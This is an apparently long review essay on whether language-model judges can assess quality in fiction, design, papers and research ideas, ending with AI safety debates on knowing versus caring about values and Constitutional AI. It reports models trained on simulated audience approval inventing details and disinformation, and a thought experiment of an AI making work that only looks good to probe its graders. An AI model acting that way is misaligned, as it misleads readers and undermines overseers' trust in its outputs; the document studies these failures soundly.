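Noise in the human ratings also limited how high the correlation could be, because each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. If two volunteers' scores correlated at 0.12, as the students' scores did in Kaufman and Baer's comparison of poetry ratings, an average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.23. A judge that perfectly predicted the whole population's average rating of each story would then correlate with the observed averages at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23.

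Translation may have added more noise. Ninety-one percent of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some volunteers may have judged those stories from a machine translation.

The volunteers ranged from professors to people with no academic background, so the study doesn't measure agreement with experts. It also tested only one model judge, and Tutone and colleagues note that commercial models might behave differently.

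### Judging the parts of a passage

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the sentences that make a story succeed or fail, as a good critic usually can. Twenty-six professional writers closely read short passages, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by language models. For each highlighted expression, the writers recorded whether it made sense by itself, whether it fitted the passage, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

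One writer praised the vivid metaphor in a line from a human story, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". GPT-5 had a character say the morning blessings in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is unusual but was marked as not fitting its context.

Saakyan and colleagues then asked models to find the expressions that the writers had marked, and scored the models using F1, which combines the share of a model's picks that the writers had marked with the share of the writers' marked expressions that the model found. If the writers marked ten expressions and a model lists twelve, five of which match, its F1 is 2 × 5 / (10 + 12), or about 45 on a scale of 100.

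GPT-5 scored about 41 at finding novel expressions, compared with about 10 for random selection. It scored only 13.5 at finding expressions that didn't fit, compared with 2.3 at random. It missed most of what the writers considered faults, so a generator that relied on it for criticism would probably keep many of them.

The writers also disagreed with one another. They called an expression novel in about 7% of their 8,618 judgements. Those roughly 600 judgements covered 589 different expressions, so few expressions can have struck more than one writer as novel.

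Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement of 0.78 on novelty, using a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. They chose it because ordinary kappa can be misleading when one answer is rare. But with so few expressions marked as novel, ordinary kappa would be only about 0.15. With so little agreement, no model could match every writer, so a score of 41 may be better than it looks. To interpret that score, we would need to know how well a fourth writer could find the expressions the other three had marked.

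GPT-5's choices did give some indication of quality. In a separate set of comparisons, three expert writers tended to prefer the passage where GPT-5 had found more novel expressions relative to length. The number of faults GPT-5 found didn't predict their preferences.

Simple programs are a poor substitute for this kind of reading. A program can check whether a sequence of words already appears in trillions of words of text. The most unusual expressions by this measure were more likely to be creative, but the writers still judged expressions in the most unusual quarter not creative about 91% of the time. Tutone and colleagues tested the Creativity Index, a published measure based on the same idea, and found a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity.

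Giving reasons didn't make the judges on LitBench more accurate. Fein and colleagues trained some models to choose a story directly and others to explain their choice first. The best model that chose directly scored about 78%, while those that explained first scored 72%. However, the models that explained first learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. Their lower scores may be due to poor explanations rather than to reasoning itself.

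### Comparing the fiction studies

The three fiction studies asked different raters for different kinds of verdict, and tested different models:

| Study | Raters | What the judge had to do | Judge | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | Choose between two stories | Trained Llama 8B | 78% | 50% |
| Tutone and colleagues | Mixed volunteers | Score a story for creativity | Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | Tau of 0.23 | 0 |
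| Saakyan and colleagues | Professional writers | Find novel expressions | Prompted GPT-5 | F1 of 41 | 10 |

The popularity of a story with at least ten votes is a steadier target than the average of two people's ratings. Choosing between two stories also prevents a judge from giving everything full marks. Fein and colleagues' best judge was trained on tens of thousands of verdicts from the same forum, while Tutone and colleagues' judge was given only a definition of each quality.

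Training wasn't always better than prompting. Saakyan and colleagues trained several models on the writers' marks, and none of them did as well as the large prompted models. They had only about a hundred passages to train on, which may have been too few.

Only Saakyan and colleagues used professional writers, and they mostly tested whether models could find particular phrases. LitBench's 78% is therefore not evidence that a model can judge a whole story as an expert would.

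### A preference for machine writing

Model judges can also favour their own output. This is harder to detect than a position bias, because a model's own work might be better. A tester can have several models judge their own and one another's work, then compare their verdicts with those of people who don't know who wrote what. A model that ranks its own work higher than the other models and the people do probably has this bias.

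Tutone and colleagues found that their judge, Llama, preferred machine writing in general. They describe its high scores for AI stories as self-preference, but Llama hadn't written any of those stories. On novelty, it rated the AI stories 0.70 points higher than the human ones, while people rated them only 0.15 points higher. On creativity, the two gaps were almost the same (0.10 for Llama and 0.11 for people), although Llama had little room to score the AI stories higher.

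Li and colleagues found that model judges preferred machine writing in academic prose. They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from well-written research papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of similar length. Both models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders, and had to choose the better one. They chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which model judged it.

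Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section. Judges using these rubrics gave the replacement the higher score every time. The rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention. The models tended to write a miniature version of the whole paper, which met many of these criteria, while the human authors had deliberately left details out.

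Li and colleagues assume that the original sections were better than the replacements, and in this part of their study they didn't ask experts to compare them. The assumption is reasonable for carefully selected papers, but some of the replacements may have been improvements. Without human judgements, we can't tell how many of the model judges' choices were mistakes.

### Tuning a rubric on expert writing

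Li and colleagues tried to correct the judges by changing the instructions that generate the rubrics. They used 52 missing sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for tuning and five for checking the results. The procedure works like this:

1. A model, Muse Spark 1.1, writes a replacement for each missing section.
2. Following the current instructions, the model reads the rest of the paper and writes a rubric for the section, without seeing the human version.
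3. A judge uses the rubric to score the human section and the replacement.
4. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, sees the average difference between the two scores, along with the cases in which the replacement scored higher. It rewrites the instructions to favour the human sections more strongly.
5. The process repeats seven times, and Li and colleagues keep the best version of the instructions.

They limited the length of the instructions so that Kimi couldn't simply keep adding criteria. They also told it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

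The replacements at first scored 4.2 points higher than the human sections on the five papers kept for checking. After five rounds, the human sections scored 2.76 points higher. The replacements' scores fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human sections' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new rubrics gave less credit for covering everything and more for selecting what belonged in the section and stating it concisely.

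A good rubric also needs a capable judge. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, still preferred machine-written stories and Wikipedia articles when it applied tuned rubrics. For academic papers, Li and colleagues tuned the rubrics with Muse Spark as the judge, but GPT-5.6 still favoured the human-written sections when it applied them.

### Quality or the marks of a human author

This procedure always treats the human-written section as the better one. A rubric that only detected human authorship would therefore do as well as one that measured quality, and telling Kimi to avoid superficial clues doesn't guarantee that it did.

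Li and colleagues' results for papers sorted by how well they were written suggest that the rubrics measure quality. The human sections beat GPT-5.6's replacements by 1.39 points in the best papers, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. If the rubrics detected only authorship, we would expect about the same gap in all three groups. But human sections scored higher even in the worst papers, so the rubrics could be measuring quality and also giving some credit for human authorship.

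Li and colleagues also trained a generator, Qwen3.5-27B, to score well on tuned rubrics, then compared its writing with the untrained version's. In blind comparisons of sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained version's by 16 to 2. In a similar experiment with stories, they preferred the trained version's by 19 to 1. These margins are too large to be luck, and suggest that the rubrics captured something readers value. However, the judges had developed the method themselves, and they compared the trained generator's writing only with the untrained version's, not with human writing or a stronger model's.

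Training made the generator's stories less like human writing in some ways. Their sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 13 before training and 17 in the human stories, and they had fewer paragraphs than either. Their rubric score still rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where human writing scores 10. The story rubric's scores therefore did not depend only on these surface features, and the rubric did not prevent sentences from becoming much too long for the original author's style.

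The scores of other models on the academic rubrics point to a third possibility. Li and colleagues tuned three sets of rubrics, each against the generator as it was at that stage of training. With human sections again set at 10, these are some of the scores that GPT-5.6 gave as the judge:

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
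| Generator trained on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

Training the generator on the first rubrics raised its score on them above that of human writing, but lowered its score on the second rubrics from 10.4 to 7.0. The training apparently introduced new faults that the first rubrics didn't penalise, which is consistent with overoptimisation.

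The second rubrics also rated GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 above the human authors, so they can't be general detectors of human authorship, or good measures of quality if the human sections really are better. A simpler explanation is that each set of rubrics describes the faults of the generator it was tuned against. Such rubrics are useful for training that generator, but they fall short of an expert's standard, which should also work on writers the expert has never read.

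Researchers could separate quality from authorship by testing the rubrics on pairs of human-written sections. Experts would choose the better section in each pair, and a rubric that only recognised human writing would do no better than chance. LitBench already uses pairs of human stories, so its judges can't succeed by spotting machine writing, but its labels come from voters instead of experts.

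### Visual design

A judge of posters or slides has to decide how the parts of an image work together. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that writes code for posters, slides and dashboards, and a judge that scores the resulting images. For each of 300 requests, the judge answers about 36 yes-or-no questions and must identify the part of the image that supports each answer. If it answers "unclear", the design fails that question.

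Some of the checklist's questions are almost mechanical, such as whether all the digits of "98.2%" are visible in an infographic about health insurance. Others need much more judgement, such as whether the colours are so good that "a designer taking this over would change nothing". The checklist breaks the task into parts, but a model still has to judge what a designer would want to change.

To compare the scores with people's preferences, Gao and colleagues showed participants two designs for the same request and asked which was better. Three people judged each pair, and a tie counted as half an agreement. The study also tested the automatic scores from three other design benchmarks, using different images. The table shows how often people preferred the design with the higher score, depending on how far apart the two scores were as a share of the scale:

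| Source of the score | Less than 5% apart | 5% to 15% apart | At least 15% apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesCode checklist | 66.7% | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| Design2Code | 44.7% | 66.8% | 82.5% |
| SlidesBench | No figure | 74.0% | 91.3% |
| GDB/lica | 52.6% | 74.7% | 90.2% |

Every method agreed with people more than 80% of the time on pairs whose scores were far apart. Design2Code mainly measures how closely a web page matches a target, so judging these pairs correctly doesn't require much taste. The AesCode checklist's advantage was largest on pairs with close scores, though some of it may be due to the different images.

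Overall agreement depends on how many easy pairs the test contains. If a third of the pairs fell into each column, the checklist would agree with people about 80% of the time. If 60% were close and the rest were evenly divided, the same checklist would agree about 75% of the time. A developer choosing among several designs from one good generator will mostly face close pairs, so 67% is the better guide.

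Before the main test, Gao and colleagues revised the checklist procedure on 50 other requests until it agreed with annotators' rankings more than 90% of the time, and then kept it fixed. This is a legitimate way to develop a judge, but the checklist therefore reflects those annotators' preferences as well as the model's own assessments of design.

The participants didn't need any design training, so the results show how well the judge predicts what people in general prefer. A professional designer might reject a layout as unoriginal even if most participants liked it.

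Gao and colleagues used a different set of questions to train their generator. The questions covered whether an icon was present and well placed, but deliberately left out what it depicted, because the example image might show a different picture in the same place. After training, the larger version of the generator often drew icons that were hard to recognise. Of 30 requests that tested for meaningful elements such as icons, it failed 23% in at least two of three attempts, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5.

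## Whether later outcomes can replace human raters

How people respond to a work after its release can be evidence of its value, even if no one is asked to rate it. Researchers cite a paper, customers buy a novel, and programmers keep or rewrite a function. An outcome signal is a response of this kind, used in place of a rater's verdict.

Outcome signals could give developers cheap training data for a judge. They could also help test independent judgement, which requires evidence other than raters' verdicts. But most outcome signals still come from people. A citation shows that a researcher found a paper worth mentioning, so a judge trained on citations still learns from human judgements.

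### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues trained model judges to predict which of two scientific papers had more citations. They took 2.1 million papers from before 2025 and paired papers from the same subfield that had appeared at about the same time, since older papers and papers in busier fields tend to have more citations. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its total. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not with one that had 15. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

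For each pair, the judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and picks one paper. It makes eight attempts, each scoring 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely, without anyone writing a rubric or explaining what makes a paper important.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on every pair of papers in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it named the right paper both times. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25% (0.5 × 0.5), one that always named the first paper would score 0%, and one that picked a paper at random and stuck to it would score 50%. Training can therefore raise the score partly by making a judge more consistent.

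These are the scores of their best judge, which has 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs like those used in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 pairs ranked by peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs ranked by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| 160 pairs of biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |

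GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The trained judge got about 11 more pairs in 1,000 right, a difference that could easily be luck. A large general model can apparently predict citations about as well as a smaller model trained to do it.

Training also raised the judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers from the last four months of 2025. These papers appeared after the release of the model the judge was built on, so they can't have been in its pretraining text, as some of the older papers may have been.

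A version trained only on computer science scored 76.4% across all fields, about seven points above the untrained model. In physics it scored 70.9%, compared with 64.4% before training and 81.2% for the judge trained on every field. So some of what predicts citations in computer science also predicts them in physics, but a lot of it doesn't.

The high score on peer reviews is less impressive because the comparisons were easy. Tong and colleagues took papers from the top and bottom tenths of submissions to a machine learning conference, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale, and editors rarely need help choosing between papers that far apart.

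### What a citation measures

In one example that Tong and colleagues reproduce, the judge compared a paper on an optimisation algorithm with a paper on generating training data. It correctly chose the first, reasoning that optimisation algorithms stay relevant while methods for producing data change quickly. This is a sensible prediction about the two topics, but it would be just as sensible if the first paper were careless and the second excellent.

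The judge saw only titles and abstracts, which won't show a gap in a proof or a badly run experiment, so it couldn't have checked the quality of either paper in much depth.

Tong and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. They compared papers linked to the same computer scientist and published in the same quarter, and also compared papers with very similar abstracts. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in these tests, so the judge had learned more than which research groups and broad subjects are popular. It may still have learned which version of a subject is in fashion.

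Citations also depend on earlier citations. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard model in which a paper's chance of gaining a new citation is proportional to the number it already has. If one paper has ten citations and an equally good paper has one, the first is ten times as likely to receive the next. A small early advantage, perhaps from a well-timed conference talk, can then grow into a citation gap large enough to produce a training label.

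### Training a generator of research ideas

Tong and colleagues next trained a generator to propose research. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. These proposed studies are unpublished and have no citations, so a judge has to supply the reward. The researchers used a smaller judge, with four billion parameters.

The generator writes several ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward is the share of its comparisons that an idea wins:

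reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

In a group of four ideas, an idea with three wins scores 1 and an idea with two wins scores 0.67. Each group in the experiment had eight ideas and required 28 comparisons.

Three other language models then compared ideas from the generator before and after training. By majority vote, they preferred the trained version's idea for 81.5% of 200 papers. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%. On 200 later papers, the figures were 83.0% with the citation-trained judge and 70.5% with the other. So the citation data helped, but training against a judge without it produced most of the improvement.

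Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The three models judged which idea would get more citations, and they could have shared the training judge's mistakes. As a check, Tong and colleagues had the models vote on pairs of published papers, and they were right 84.4% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because a published abstract reports what its authors found, while a generator can predict any result for an untested idea. Training may have taught it to predict more attractive results.

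### Decisions inside a task

Outcomes can arrive much sooner when a program can measure them. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that agents make partway through long programming and research tasks. It defines an agent's taste as its ability to make good choices before the results are visible, and measures it as the share of decision points at which the agent picks the option that later turned out better.

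In one task, an agent had to repair a language model whose table of word representations had been corrupted. One attempt retrained the table on ordinary text and reduced the model's error score to 7.38. Another repeatedly multiplied the whole table by different constants, looking for the best scale, and reduced the score only to 10.15. Pan and colleagues showed other models the work up to the point where the attempts diverged and asked them which approach to take.

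Pan and colleagues took decision points from pairs of attempts at the same task, where one attempt succeeded, and from single attempts in which the agent hit a failure with one approach and recovered with another. A model searched thousands of records and proposed 4,657 decision points. The researchers discarded questions that four other models could all answer from the wording of the options. They also discarded questions unless all four agreed with the label after reading the full record. This left 502 questions, 390 about software engineering and 112 about AI research.

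Two people also each reviewed 100 questions, including some that the filters had removed. After seeing what happened, they thought one decision was clearly better in 172 of their 200 judgements, and they agreed with the label in 170 of those. In the other 28, they saw no meaningful difference or thought the decision didn't explain the result.

As with the citation judge, an answer counts only if it is right in both orders. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over the two fields. Giving it more time to reason made no difference. Scores fell as the deciding evidence moved further into the future:

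| When the better option becomes clear | Questions | Average score of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| The existing hints are enough together | 219 | 42.9% |
| After the next step | 56 | 31.5% |
| After a completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% |

Pan and colleagues describe 21.0% as close to random guessing, which gives 25% if a model's two answers are independent. But the strongest models usually choose the same option both times. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice when the order changed on only 54 of the 502 questions, and it chose the worse option both times on 156. A model that consistent would score nearly 50% by guessing, so if it scored near 20%, it probably tended to prefer the option that turned out worse.

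The selection of questions helps explain this. In 330 of the 502 questions, an agent had actually taken the worse option before recovering, presumably because it looked better at the time. The filter then removed the questions that were easiest to answer from their wording. The decisions in the set are therefore unusually easy to get wrong, and 59.7% underestimates how often the best model decides well in ordinary work.

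### Training on hindsight

Pan and colleagues also used the recorded outcomes to train a model. They used two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They told one copy, the teacher, which option had turned out better, and it generated reasoning that led to that option. They gave the other copy, the student, only the information the agent had at the time, and trained it to move its word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's. They chose this method because a model trained on the bare answers would tend to memorise them.

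On engineering tasks that the student hadn't trained on, its score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. If each order counts separately, so that guessing gives 50%, it rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. The untrained model did worse than guessing, as we would expect if the appealing option is often wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to mark down appealing options in this set of questions, which would make its judgements worse elsewhere.

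Pan and colleagues also tested whether the student's choices were useful in practice. They turned its choices for 41 programming tasks outside its training data into written advice for another agent. That agent completed 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice, and 39.0% with advice that was always correct.

This is a large gain, but earlier attempts at the same tasks had already shown where agents went wrong, and the student only had to choose between two options at each of those points. The notes also included an instruction for the agent to run its own checks before submitting. The experiment didn't compare these notes with notes written by the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the student's better judgement.

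The outcomes were narrow. Pan and colleagues give the example of a clean program and a hasty one that pass the same tests, though the clean one is easier to change later. Their engineering labels depend on tests at the end of a single task, so they can't reflect this advantage. Detecting it would require records of what happened when other programmers came back to the code months later.

### When an audience rewards the wrong thing

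People can buy, share or vote for something before they know whether it is good. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over audiences in simulations of sales, elections and social media. In the sales simulation, the model wrote two pitches for a real product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the model trained on the pitch most of them preferred. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

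Here are some results from the second version. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, and the last two columns give the share of messages with the fault:

| Task and model | Win rate | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
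| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou looked for five kinds of fault in both models, and nine of the ten combinations of model and fault got worse. The increases varied a lot in size. The sales test covered about a thousand products, and the increase was roughly three misleading pitches, which could be chance. On social media, Qwen went from about 17 posts with disinformation to about 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. In one example, a trained model's post inflated the number of deaths in a news story.

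The instructions required the models to be truthful, and nobody rewarded them for lying. But the simulated audience saw only the messages, not the news article or the product description, so it could not notice invented details. Training on its choices could reward inventions that made a message more attractive. This resembles overoptimisation, except that the developer trains on the outcome itself rather than on a model's prediction of it.

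A language model played every member of the audience, and another model identified the faults, so the figures may not carry over to real customers. Real customers also eventually see what they bought, and if they return it, the refund corrects the record of the sale. But a developer who trains on the first week's sales will finish before most of the refunds arrive.

### Works that wait for recognition

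Waiting longer doesn't always solve the problem, because some works take decades to find the people who value them. Researchers who study citations use the name "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention. Ke and colleagues looked for such papers among 22 million, using a score that compares each paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak year:

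B = sum over years t of (line(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t, and the sum runs up to the peak year. If a paper has no citations for nine years and then 20 in its tenth, the line rises by two a year and B is 90. If its citations grow steadily along the line, B is 0.

Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on the statistical method now called principal component analysis has a B of 3,978, and its citations rose sharply only in 2002. Citations of the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete rose sharply in 1994. For a 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide, the rise came in 2007, after interest in graphene had given chemists a new reason to use the method. A perfect judge of chemistry in 1958 might have admired the method but could hardly have known what it would be useful for.

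Ke and colleagues found that delays in recognition range continuously from slight to extreme, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They also found that about 80% of the top thousand sleeping beauties got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Experts in a paper's own field may therefore be the wrong people to judge its value.

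However, citations to most papers peak early. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the longer a paper goes almost uncited, the less likely it is ever to attract attention. So for a typical pair of papers, early citations are probably a fair guide to later ones. The mistakes are rare but serious, and the misjudged papers may include useful work. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) found that patents cite sleeping beauties significantly more than normal papers.

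The delay affects the citation judge. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can expect to ever receive, but they can count only those it has so far. Suppose paper A gets 20 citations a year for five years and then none, while paper B gets two a year for ten years and then 30 a year. After five years, A leads by 100 to 10, and the pair passes every threshold for inclusion. B overtakes A in the thirteenth year, but by then a judge may have learned from the pair that work like B is unimportant. For the 2025 papers, the researchers counted citations in July 2026, when the oldest paper was less than 19 months old. They acknowledge that their labels miss delayed recognition.

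*Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) lists conservatism, errors of judgement and a discipline's immaturity among the possible reasons for late recognition, and mentions Gregor Mendel, whose work on inheritance in plants took three decades to win acceptance. It also describes a physics paper that was first cited after about ten years. A 2004 study of "sleeping beauties", papers that go largely unnoticed for years before attracting many citations, used the physics paper as an extreme example, and researchers in management and marketing have since cited it for that reason. Those citations add to its total but don't show that anyone in those fields valued its physics.

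Chance plays a part too. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, a simulation of scientists who choose citations at random produced an ordinary paper that faded after ten years, as if its topic had gone out of fashion, and one that took off only after ten years. But simple chance doesn't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper had a B above 30, while one paper in the real data had a B of 1,722.

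### Outcomes for code, fiction and art

Fiction and art have no close equivalent of the citation, and their outcomes are harder to interpret. The table compares some of the options:

| Work | Outcome | Usual delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Passing hidden tests | Seconds to hours | Whether the program was worth writing |
| Code | Someone undoes or repairs it | Days to months | Faults that nobody has noticed |
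| Code | It survives in the codebase | Years | Whether people kept it only because they were afraid to change it |
| Fiction | Sales | Weeks to years | Whether buyers finished the book or liked it |
| Fiction | People still read it | Decades | Good books that went out of print |
| Poster | Ticket sales | Days to weeks | How many people would have come anyway |
| Painting | Resale price | Years to decades | Whether the buyer wanted the picture or an investment |

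The quick outcomes mostly measure usefulness, and often only part of it, while those that better reflect worth tend to come late. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly during Herman Melville's lifetime, and critics came to regard it as a masterpiece mainly in the 1920s, about 70 years after publication. A model trained to judge novels by their sales in the 1850s would have learned to reject it.

Outcomes also exist only for released works. A publisher knows how its novels sold but not how the rejected manuscripts would have sold. A model trained on those sales to judge manuscripts has therefore never learned from the kind of bad manuscript that makes up most submissions. This problem is easier to avoid with code, because an agent can try each option on its own copy of the program, as in the work of Pan and colleagues.

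An online fiction site could do something similar by randomly showing readers one of two endings and recording what they read next. Both groups would see the same author and cover, so a difference in what they read next would be due to the endings. The experiment would still measure what readers like in the short term, and a cliffhanger might win for the same reason that an inflated death toll did.

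These signals get weaker as more work is generated. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers who each read ten new stories a year. With 500 new stories, each gets 20 readings on average. With 50,000, at least four fifths get none, so they produce no outcomes for a model to learn from. The site could use a judge to decide which stories to show people, but the stories it rated highest would then get most of the readers, and the next set of training data would seem to confirm its choices.

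Using old books avoids the delay, since we already know which novels of the 1850s people still read. But current language models have been trained on a century of praise for *Moby-Dick*, so if one picks that book from a list, its choice may only reflect that praise. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before 1860 to predict which novels of the 1850s readers would admire a hundred years later.

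## Whether a model that judges well acts on its judgement

A model that could pick out the novels of the 1850s that readers still admire might still write a dull novel itself. It might lack the skill to write well, as most critics do, or it might have the skill but aim at something else, such as whatever its training rewarded. To test whether a model has internalised its judgement and follows it even when its work isn't being scored, researchers need evidence about the model's own work as well as its verdicts.

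AI safety researchers have argued for years about a similar gap between knowing what people value and acting on it. Their examples are mostly moral, but a coding model could have the same gap.

### Knowing and caring

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about one part of AI safety. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI.

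Yudkowsky wrote about a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building. The genie can grant the wish by throwing her out, because the wish didn't specify that she should survive unhurt. People care about so many things that nobody could list them all in advance. Soares made a similar point with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

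Barnett said MIRI's researchers had treated it as hard to specify a function that rates how good any outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person could, and also hard to make an AI aim to maximise that function. He thought GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, because it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean instead of what they literally say. Developers can also see and use its answers, which they couldn't do with a system that understood human values but gave deceptive answers about them or none at all.

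He added that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something as complicated as human values into an AI's own preferences, and that being able to predict those values did little to solve this. In a 2017 research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI had similarly noted that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then decide that contraception is wrong.

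Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early. But neither thought this showed what a system would care about.

Soares also doubted that GPT-4 had solved the specification problem. A model can answer everyday dilemmas well and still have a standard that fails once a powerful system optimises for it. This is the worry about overoptimisation, applied to moral judgement. Barnett thought that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at identifying what is worth pursuing. Soares didn't dispute the comparison, but he denied that ordinary people could directly identify what is worth pursuing in a form that would be safe to give to a superintelligent optimiser. They disagreed partly about how good a specification has to be.

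Another reply was that a program could phone a random person and ask them what is good. The program would then have access to human judgement but no reason to follow it. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and have all the relevant information. That would make the model's advice much more useful, but the system would still have to act on it.

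A model's knowledge of what is good may help developers train it to act well. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and good workmanship when developers begin to shape its behaviour, so training could in principle motivate it to pursue them. But the model also has a concept of what a grader will accept, and training could motivate it to pursue that instead.

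### What each side would accept as evidence

Barnett offered to bet that models would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people. He also asked his critics to name a kind of moral judgement that people can make but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. An example that held up would count against him, and so would evidence that models often ignore what users mean, because he had cited GPT-4's behaviour as well as its answers.

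Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, then asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do. He didn't expect near-future models to suggest anything like having the machines pursue what people would want after careful reflection. If one did, he would count it as some evidence of deep and original thought, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model cared about the answer.

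One participant accepted that language models already care about people's preferences to some extent, but doubted that this would survive much greater optimisation pressure. They said they would be more optimistic if developers could build models that nobody could talk out of their safeguards, without relying on separate filters. This can be tested, but a failure would show that a model's judgement doesn't control what it does only if the model helped with a request it still called harmful. If someone had tricked it into thinking the request was harmless, the fault would lie in its judgement.

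Soares also recalled a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what they approve of. Only cases where appearances mislead can distinguish the two, so the AI could make something that only looks good and see whether people rate it highly. If they do, it has learned that its training rewards approval.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

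Developers have tried to close the gap by using a model's judgement to change its behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels identifying harmful answers. The developers wrote a short list of principles and used it as follows:

1. A model answers a request that is likely to draw out a harmful response.
2. The developers show the model one of the principles and ask it to criticise its answer.
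3. The model revises the answer to deal with the criticism. It can repeat this with other principles.
4. The developers train a model on the revised answers, so that it learns to give such answers immediately.
5. The new model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and a model judge says which answer in each pair fits a principle better.
6. These verdicts train a reward model, which the developers then use in reinforcement learning.

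The first four steps turn a judgement the model makes when asked into something it does without being asked. A coding model could similarly write a function that does four jobs, criticise it for doing so, and split it into four functions. After training on many such revisions, it might write four functions from the start.

But the model might have learned why long functions are hard to change, or only that revised answers contain short functions. If it learned only the latter, it would probably also split up functions that were easier to understand whole. The last two steps again train the model to raise a score, with all the risks of training against a model judge.

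Self-rewarding models rely even less on outside input. The same model writes several answers and scores them, and developers train it to prefer the answers it scored highly. They then repeat the process with the new version, which may also have become a better judge. If this works, the model's behaviour moves closer to the judgements it gives when asked. But a model that mistakes length for depth will reward itself for length, and making its behaviour match its judgement won't correct the mistake. The gains may also be short-lived, as they were when Song and colleagues trained models on filtered sets of the models' own answers.

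### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, which says the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement in its model, Claude, to relying on strict rules. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them. Anthropic wants Claude to understand situations well enough to work out any rules for itself, and to find the best action in cases the rules don't cover.

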